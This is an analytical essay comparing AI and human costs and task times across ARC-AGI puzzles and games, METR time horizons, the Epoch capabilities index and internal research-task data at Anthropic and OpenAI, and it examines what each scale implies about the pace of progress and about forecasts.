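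These comparisons date quickly because the price of a given capability keeps falling. In Epoch AI's example, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that, if the price falls tenfold each year. Epoch AI also warns that the decline may slow, and that the cheaper models may look better on benchmarks than they are in practice. In the earlier example of a system with an eight-hour horizon at a fifth of the human cost, a tenfold fall in price would extend that horizon to about 25 hours without any improvement in the system's abilities.

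Lower prices help much less if long tasks are expensive because agents fail at them. *Agent economics*, a rough calculation that its author has since revised, combines Ord's half-life curve with inference costs. If an agent has to repeat a task until it succeeds, the cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's cost grows only in proportion to it. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours and each attempt costs 5% as much as a person. Its cost per success then equals a person's cost on tasks of about 8.6 hours. A tenfold fall in price raises this to 15.3 hours, while doubling the half-life instead raises it to 17.3. The falling failure rate that Ord later accepted would raise this limit, but repeated attempts tend to fail together, which would lower it.

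Cheaper tokens would not have cut the cost of METR's speedrun attempts much either, since experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A tenfold fall in token prices would have cut the total for those runs by at most about 27%. New models are more likely than cheaper tokens to make those results obsolete. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and that Anthropic claims Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends.

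## Tasks that are quick for people and expensive for AI, and the reverse

An AI system's costs are easiest to compare with a wage when the tasks that take people longest are also the most expensive for AI. Some tasks are far from fitting this pattern. In 2024 an AI system used thousands of dollars of computation on each of a set of puzzles that take people about half a minute. In 2026 AI rewrote half a million lines of code in 11 days, work that could have taken one programmer years.

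### A puzzle in coloured squares

The best-known tasks that are quick for people but expensive for AI are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 and the nonprofit ARC Prize now runs. In each picture puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

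*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one such puzzle. The solver must crop the picture to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured shapes, and put each one into the hole of the same shape inside the frame. People can recognise this as similar to a child's shape-sorting toy. A language model usually receives the grid as rows of numbers, so a vertical line 30 cells tall becomes one number in each of 30 rows.

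*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version of the benchmark, reports that puzzles in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, take people about 30 seconds on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles before the contests began scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle.

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its o3 model at two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 puzzles that were not public.

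| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The higher-compute setting solved 12 more puzzles than the lower one, at an extra cost of about $38,000 per additional puzzle solved. It used 172 times as much computation but took only about 11 times as long, presumably because many of the samples ran in parallel.

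The dollar figures are rough. OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price, and it has since changed which model it uses. Chollet and colleagues put the costs at $200 and $20,000. On any of these estimates, o3 cost more than a person.

ARC Prize guessed that o3-preview was searching through possible chains of reasoning, which would explain the enormous token counts. Search had solved some of these puzzles before. In the first contest, in 2020, the leading entries tried combinations of simple operations on the grids. The best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, so methods that involved very little abstract reasoning could solve almost half of the puzzles.

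The cost gap on ARC-AGI-1 closed little more than a year later. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That was about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people, and thousands of times less than o3-preview cost at its higher setting.

### Harder puzzles, and what "humans score 100%" means

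ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles designed to resist brute-force search. Many combine several rules or require steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. To check that people could still solve them, Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 volunteers, who made 13,405 attempts and succeeded in 62% of them. The successful attempts took a median of 2.2 minutes. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with success.

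People are said to be able to solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 because ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. A typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all. Averaged across the final puzzles, 75% of human attempts succeeded.

The human times vary too. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives about five. The lower average may include many easier puzzles that ARC Prize tested but left out of the final set. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the same human data, gives about 1.5 minutes at the 10th percentile and 20 minutes at the 90th.

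AI scores rose from almost zero to well above the average person's in just over a year. The figures below come from Chollet and colleagues, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize (2025), the post by thezvi, and the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column is the total cost divided by the number of puzzles solved.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per puzzle solved |
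|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | $2.52 | $84 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | $0.96 | $1.25 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – | – |

Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise, so o3 in effect failed. The volunteers cost roughly $11 to $14 per correct answer, counting the $5 bonus and their session fees spread over the puzzles they solved. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore already cheaper than a person on the puzzles it could solve, but it couldn't solve most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the average volunteer, and GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead.

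Part of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to generate thousands of them, keep the solutions that a program confirms are correct, and train the model on the reasoning that led to them. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that ARC puzzles are well represented in at least one model's training data. When ARC Prize tested a version of Gemini 3, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

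The test puzzles were private, so this shows familiarity with the format rather than memorised answers. But it weakens the claim that models had learned to pick up an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, as people do, because a model trained on a million similar puzzles may already have learned most of the rules in the test. Such training isn't the whole explanation, since according to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without reasoning at length still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

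### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls. ARC Prize designed the games to take people no more than about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes.

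The score measures how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is the median for people who finished the level. If that median is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third counts three times as much as the first. A very efficient level can make up for a slow one, but a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the system finished.

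These rules make low scores look even lower. In a game with six levels, the first carries 1/21 of the weight. A system that finished just that level in every game, using three times as many actions as a person, would score 1/21 × 1/9, or about 0.5%. The best score around launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That score could therefore reflect some success on the opening levels, whereas people could solve every game.

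*Workspace Optimization* (2026) explains that ARC Prize changed the rules in April 2026. Until then, ARC Prize made the comparison with the second-best person on each level and capped level scores at 1. It also republished 15 of the games, so comparing scores from before and after the change is slightly unreliable.

The gap lasted about six months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

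### What the harness let Astra remember

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. With both at the highest effort setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. (The 99.9% came from a lower setting.)

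Missing context had therefore made the games much harder for Astra, whereas a person playing a game doesn't lose their train of thought after every move. OpenAI had made the same complaint in July about the test of GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) shows a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

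A harness built for the benchmark would defeat the purpose of the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings available to every customer, if the tester reports them along with the cost. This seems reasonable, since people would use the model under those conditions. But better memory wasn't the only cause of the improvement. Even in the harness that withheld its earlier reasoning, Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had in July.

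*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well systems do on these games. Every frame contains 4,096 cells, and a system that misreads which of them form an object will plan badly. If the paper is right, the games partly fail to measure reasoning, which is what ARC Prize meant to test. Poor perception may well explain the failures of weaker models, but it is a poor explanation of Astra's failures in the Standard harness, which largely disappeared when the model could retain more information.

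Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, when run with the Provider Adapter harness at the highest effort. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong. But the score counts only actions in the game. A model can try out a hundred moves in its reasoning before making one, which raises the cost of the run but counts as a single action.

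The 99.9% run still cost $18,817 for the whole set of games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,000 successful human attempts, far more than the number of games in the set. On this task, AI had overtaken people in score but was still much more expensive.

Turning off Astra's reasoning didn't save money either. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning off and scored only 35.2%, while the highest effort setting cost $26,098. This is probably because a model that doesn't work out the rules makes many more moves, and each move costs money to process.

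ARC Prize also offers a comparison far less favourable to machines, pricing the electricity a human brain uses at about 0.067 cents per game. The payment to the testers is the fairer comparison for anyone deciding who should do a task, because nobody can hire a person for the cost of running their brain, and Astra's price covers chips, staff and profit as well as electricity.

### Clicks and screens

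Using a computer through its screen is a more practical example of a task that people find easy. METR found that time horizons for screen tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Software horizons were around 100 minutes in early 2025, so the leading systems had an even chance of completing screen tasks that take a person one to two and a half minutes. People succeeded about 72% of the time on OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks where AI systems failed mostly because of inaccurate clicks.

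Even a low rate of clicking errors compounds over a task, as errors do in any chain of steps. If a system clicks the right spot 97% of the time and can't recover from a miss, it completes a 20-click task only 54% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, it completes the task 98% of the time.

A task may also be hard for AI because of its interface rather than the work itself. An agent that can change a spreadsheet with a command does not need to find the right cell on a screen. The same job can therefore be hard for AI in one program and easy in another, even if it takes a person equally long in both.

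How far this gap has closed is less clear than for the ARC puzzles. OpenAI calls Astra the world's best computer-use model, but that claim only compares it with other models. The best model could still be slower or less reliable than an office worker.

### Half a million lines of code

Porting a program means rewriting it, usually in another programming language, so that it still does the same things. In July 2026, an AI port of Bun, a program developers use to run JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day.

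Nobody timed a person on the same job, so the comparison relies on a rough estimate. A programmer who translated and tested 500 lines every working day would need more than four years to finish the port. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for its speedrun contributors, that would cost about $1.3 million, or $2.40 per line. The AI port would be cheaper if it cost less than that, including human review.

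Porting a program to another language suits AI because the old program specifies almost everything the new one should do, and developers can often run its existing tests on the new version. The model needs to recall the rules of two programming languages, which appear in vast quantities in its training data, but it rarely needs a new idea. Many copies of the model can also work on different files at once.

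That last advantage raises the question of whether a port is really one long task. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and translating a thousand files may be much the same. One test is to imagine a chain of people who each work for a few hours and leave notes for the next. If the chain could finish the port at a reasonable cost, the job needs a lot of labour but not a long train of thought. AI systems suit such work because they can read notes much faster than a new colleague could. A port probably falls between one long task and many separate ones, because a decision about managing memory in one file can affect hundreds of others.

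AI agents also do better on MirrorCode, METR's test of whether they can reproduce the behaviour of existing programs, than their results on METR's time-horizon suite would suggest. METR has offered two possible reasons. MirrorCode gives agents a precise specification to check their work against, and AI companies may already train their models on similar tasks. The two reasons are hard to separate because tasks that a program can check are also the easiest to train models on.

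*ARC-AGI-3* proposes more broadly that current reasoning models can automate work in any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and a program can tell exactly whether an answer is right. This fits the Bun port. It may also explain why people's lead on the ARC puzzles didn't last, since a program can check a completed grid instantly.

But AI can still do poorly on tasks with a precise goal and an automatic check. The Erdős problems and the NanoGPT speedrun have both, yet Astra solved few of the problems, and agents gained less on the speedrun than people would have for the same $10,000. In a port, someone has already found a design that works, while the unsolved problems and the speedrun may require an approach that nobody has tried.

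### The cases side by side

| Task | Human time | AI result | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | 30 seconds | 87.5% (o3-preview) | $4,560 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2026 | 30 seconds | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $0.52 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, May 2025 | 2 to 5 minutes | 3.0% (o3) | $2.52 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | 2 to 5 minutes | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $0.96 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | A few minutes, at most about 20 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | – |
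| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026, Standard harness | A few minutes, at most about 20 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | $26,098 for all games |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026, Provider Adapter harness | A few minutes, at most about 20 | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | $18,817 for all games |
| Tasks on a computer screen, early 2025 | 1 to 2.5 minutes | About 50% (best systems) | – |
| Port of Bun, July 2026 | More than four years (rough estimate) | Done in 11 days | – |
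| Erdős problem 74, 2026 | Unsolved as of August 2026 | Solved in 6 of 6 attempts (GPT-6 Astra) | $47 to $271 per solution |

Neither human time nor AI cost changes smoothly down the table. Running AI on a puzzle that takes people half a minute once cost more than ten times as much as running it on a proof that no mathematician had found. AI results on the ARC tasks changed completely while human times stayed the same, so human time can't have made those tasks hard for the earlier systems.

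### How long "hard for AI" stays true

The ARC tasks show how quickly tasks can stop being hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months. In each case the tasks stayed the same while developers changed the models, the amount of reasoning and sometimes the harness.

Some improvement on such tasks is likely because of how designers choose them. METR noted in 2025 that some visual puzzles were designed to be harder for AI than for people, so they may not represent economically valuable work. If a task is included in a test because current models fail it, it may depend on a weakness that the next models don't share. In that case, rapid progress on the task is weak evidence of how quickly AI is improving at work that wasn't selected this way.

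The tasks didn't become easy for every AI system. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Inkling 2 Small, a model from November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which are static puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. Its skill with the puzzles evidently didn't carry over to the games. By then, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3.

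In 2024 ARC Prize proposed that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Astra's result doesn't meet that standard because the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize doesn't claim otherwise. The standard is hard to apply because people might fail to think of such a task only for lack of imagination.

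When AI has the advantage over people, it tends to keep it, because people won't get much faster at tasks like multiplying 50-digit numbers or translating half a million lines of code. Once AI can do such a job reliably for less than a person would charge, further progress can only widen its lead. Gaps in people's favor may narrow as AI gets better at puzzles that people solve in seconds.

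## What each scale says about the pace of progress

Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 99.9%. Over six months at recent rates, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about seven points and METR's time horizon roughly triples. Steady progress looks different on each scale because one uses percentages, one uses points and one uses doublings.

### Doubling times by starting year

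METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and recalculated the trend from three starting years.

| Trend since | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
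| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR's updated estimates barely changed the trend since 2019, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Fitting the trend from 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time, but leaves fewer systems to base it on. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024.

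The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 because they lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 and raised those of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but 20% is about how much the doubling time fell. The number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated pace of progress much less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts, tasks with few timings and tasks with none. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Accounting for failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

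A constant error in task times wouldn't change the trend's slope, but an error that grows with task length would. If the people METR timed on its hardest tasks were also its strongest, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than the times METR recorded. The newest systems' horizons, which depend most on the hard tasks, would then be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

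In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models that used much longer tasks than before. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold each year. In January METR had calculated a shorter doubling time of 89 days for the trend since 2024, but the difference is poor evidence of a slowdown because both the tasks and the systems had changed. On METR's first suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, also 3.6 months.

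The update also included work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded them and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

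These results show that current systems are weak at such work, but not how fast they are improving at it. If every system fails a kind of task, there is no success curve and therefore no doubling time. Judgment could be improving slowly, or it could be improving quickly but still be too weak for a test to detect the progress.

### Points per year

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports figures showing that the best rating on the Epoch index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The public ratings rose from 150 for GPT-5, from August 2025, to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, or about 15 points a year.

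At 14 points and 2.8 doublings a year, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly five points. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the enlarged suite. Astra scores 16 points higher, which corresponds to 3.2 doublings, so its horizon should be about 33 hours. That is not far from the working week that Faisal reports. The agreement is encouraging because the conversion uses METR's trend from before Astra existed. But the conversion is still a ratio of two trends, and it is too rough to turn a two-point difference between rival models into hours.

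Progress also appears to have sped up in 2024 on both scales. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for systems released in 2024 and 2025, half the original estimate of seven months. METR's tasks are mostly about coding, which AI companies concentrate on, so the post checks its result against the Epoch index and finds that progress there also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024.

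Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested for acceleration more formally by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the index, and a separate index of mathematics benchmarks. The acceleration was apparently due to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. If the horizon grew at a steady exponential rate, its logarithm would follow a straight line, so acceleration in the logarithm means that the horizon's doubling time is shrinking.

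METR still models growth as a steady exponential, which it says fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). Few reasoning models existed by then, so that comparison can't settle whether growth has since become faster than exponential.

The agreement between the two scales is weaker evidence that progress accelerated in 2024 than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that benchmarks depend partly on the models they measure, so the acceleration could be an artefact common to both scales. METR's horizons are also an input to the index and, more importantly, both scales consist mainly of tasks with checkable answers. If developers became much better at training models on such tasks in 2024, both trends would steepen. The improvement would be real, but neither scale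 could show whether it extended to other work.

### Straight lines and exponentials

In the following invented example, an AI system improves steadily. Each year it gains 15 index points and its horizon grows tenfold. The benchmark in the last column has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 on the index's scale.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 6 minutes | 5% |
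| 1 | 135 | 1 hour | 18% |
| 2 | 150 | 10 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 165 | 100 hours | 82% |
| 4 | 180 | 1,000 hours | 95% |

The index would rise in a straight line. The time horizon would seem to grow suddenly, with 900 of its 1,000 hours added in the last year. The benchmark score would seem to rise sharply in the second year and level off in the fourth. These impressions aren't mistaken, but they aren't evidence about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

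Fogelson and colleagues relate the shapes to effective training compute, which combines the computation spent on training with improvements in hardware, data and algorithms. They cite evidence that the ability scale behind the Epoch index rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and they class the time horizon among measures that follow a power law:

index = *a* + *b* × log(compute)

time horizon = *c* × compute^*d*

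Taking the logarithm of the second formula gives log(time horizon) = log *c* + *d* × log(compute). The index and the logarithm of the horizon therefore both rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and with each other. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, so the index gains the same number of points every year and the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

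"Twice as fast" therefore means something different on each scale. On the index in the example, it means 30 points a year instead of 15. The horizon's doubling time halves, which squares its yearly growth factor from 10 to 100. The benchmark score goes from 5% to 95% in two years instead of four. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score falls five- to tenfold each year. Doubling that pace would also square the factor, so the price would fall 25- to 100-fold each year.

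The scale also determines whether a leading company seems to be increasing its lead over its rivals. Suppose two developers both start at 120 index points. The leader's effective compute grows enough to add 15 points a year, while a developer with a fixed budget gains 7.5 a year from cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone. After four years the leader is ahead by 30 points on the index and by 45 percentage points on the benchmark. After eight years the lead on the index has doubled to 60 points, and the leader's horizon is 10,000 times as long, but the gap on the benchmark has shrunk to five percentage points because both developers are close to the maximum score.

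Fogelson and colleagues prove that if compute grows exponentially for two developers, the gap between them eventually disappears on any measure that has a maximum, however different their growth rates. On a measure without a maximum, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, provided its growth is reasonably regular. With base-10 logarithms, raising compute from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ increases this double logarithm only from 1 to 2. Neither the index nor the horizon grows that slowly, so under their formulas the gap never closes on either scale.

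Their figures also suggest that larger training runs are a minor cause of the horizon trend. Under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. In the simple chain-of-steps model, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a system can complete. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would therefore require about three million times as much training compute each year, which is far faster than anyone's compute is growing. This calculation is crude because real systems can repair their mistakes, but the gap is so large that most of the improvement probably comes from other sources, such as longer reasoning and training on tasks with checkable answers.

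### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company gave METR access to training and compute data, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR concluded that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

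Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the result means two years of progress in one. It doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable or that each researcher works twice as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and someone who writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments.

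dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader who had an AI model redraw METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, close to the pace of the Epoch index. If Anthropic's points are worth the same as Epoch's, 29 points amount to nearly six doublings of the time horizon in a year, or growth of more than fiftyfold. METR's reported doubling time for public models, 3.6 months, is much slower than that.

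Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7, in the technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. dprkay prefers a combination, with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Because the jump happens only once, this reading implies slower progress in the coming year than METR's line does. The chart has too few models since October 2025 to show which reading is right.

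METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. It adds that the index measures tasks that are easy to check. But the acceleration could grow if AI takes over more of the research.

METR is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR also considered new staff, new data and a research breakthrough, which might each have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic using its own AI in research, mostly to assist people.

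That last figure is the hardest to assess from outside. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The cuts cover most of the reasoning behind the 80%, as well as METR's analysis of what might slow progress. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other AI developers move faster. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation and has little confidence in that conclusion. The 1.9 is easier to check, since anyone can at least inspect the chart.

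Anthropic has tied precautions to this number. By the time AI lets it make two years of research progress in one, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August it said that its models had not reached that point. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks they apparently have. An interval of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with both views, and a different index could give a different estimate.

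### Research work at OpenAI

AI companies also record how well agents do on their employees' real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents attempted on their own.

| Human time (estimated) | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the time horizon more than doubled in seven months.

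Fitting a success curve to each pair of figures gives rough horizons. If the typical task lengths are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The horizons themselves differ much more, since METR's tasks give one of about a working week, some 18 times as long.

The same curves suggest much slower progress on reliable work. The gap between the two rows narrowed in log-odds, so October's curve is flatter than March's. Its 80% horizon is only 16 minutes, up from 13 minutes in March, which would mean a doubling about every year and a half. Two figures per curve are far too few to establish this, particularly as 80% lies well outside the range of the data. But the example shows that one set of results can yield two very different doubling times, depending on the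 success rate chosen.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. On October's curve, a drop from 79% to 25% corresponds to making a task about 40 times longer. Differences in length may explain some of the gap, since checking on a training run is often quick, but a single horizon for "research" clearly hides large differences between kinds of work.

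In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. He criticises METR's chart and the forecasts that rely on it, including *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. By his reading, influential forecasts imply that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. He says the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

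Naam attributes the gap to testing on clear-cut tasks, which are easier to mark automatically. METR largely agrees, and has found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. They therefore disagree less about today's systems than about whether success on clear-cut tasks predicts later success on messy ones.

OpenAI's figures strongly support Naam's claim about the level, but his claim about the pace is more open to doubt. It fits the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon seems to have grown at nearly METR's rate. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If staff began giving them harder tasks of the same length, the success rates would understate the improvement. Benchmarks avoid this problem because every system attempts the same tasks.

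### What forecasts inherit from the scale

Forecasts from a time horizon usually count doublings. Going from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The next table repeats the calculation with other starting points and rates from this section, counting a working month as 167 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to one-month tasks | Time to one-year tasks |
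|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, as reported) | 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 40 hours | 6.5 months (trend since 2019) | 13 months | 3 years |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's research work) | 3.6 months | 22 months | 3 years |
| 2.2 hours | 5 months | 2.6 years | 4 years |
| 16 minutes (the same work at 80% success) | 19 months | 14 years | 20 years |

The last row uses too little data to be taken as a forecast, but the table helps show where forecasters really disagree. An error in the starting horizon delays a forecast by a fixed amount, while an error in the doubling time grows for as long as the forecast runs. Even the 18-fold gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work is only 4.2 doublings, or 15 months at METR's pace, and ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is worth just over four months. Naam's argument about the level would therefore postpone the most dramatic forecasts by a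 year or two, while his argument about the pace, if right, could postpone them by a decade or more.

Forecasters can also extend the Epoch index. If the top rating keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will be about 196 two years after Astra. Some forecasters have converted such ratings back into time horizons to give them a practical meaning, but their forecasts then depend on a conversion that nobody has checked for tasks longer than about a week. Naam also criticises these conversions. Nguyen and Fithian's plateau shows that the relation between ability and human time has already changed once.

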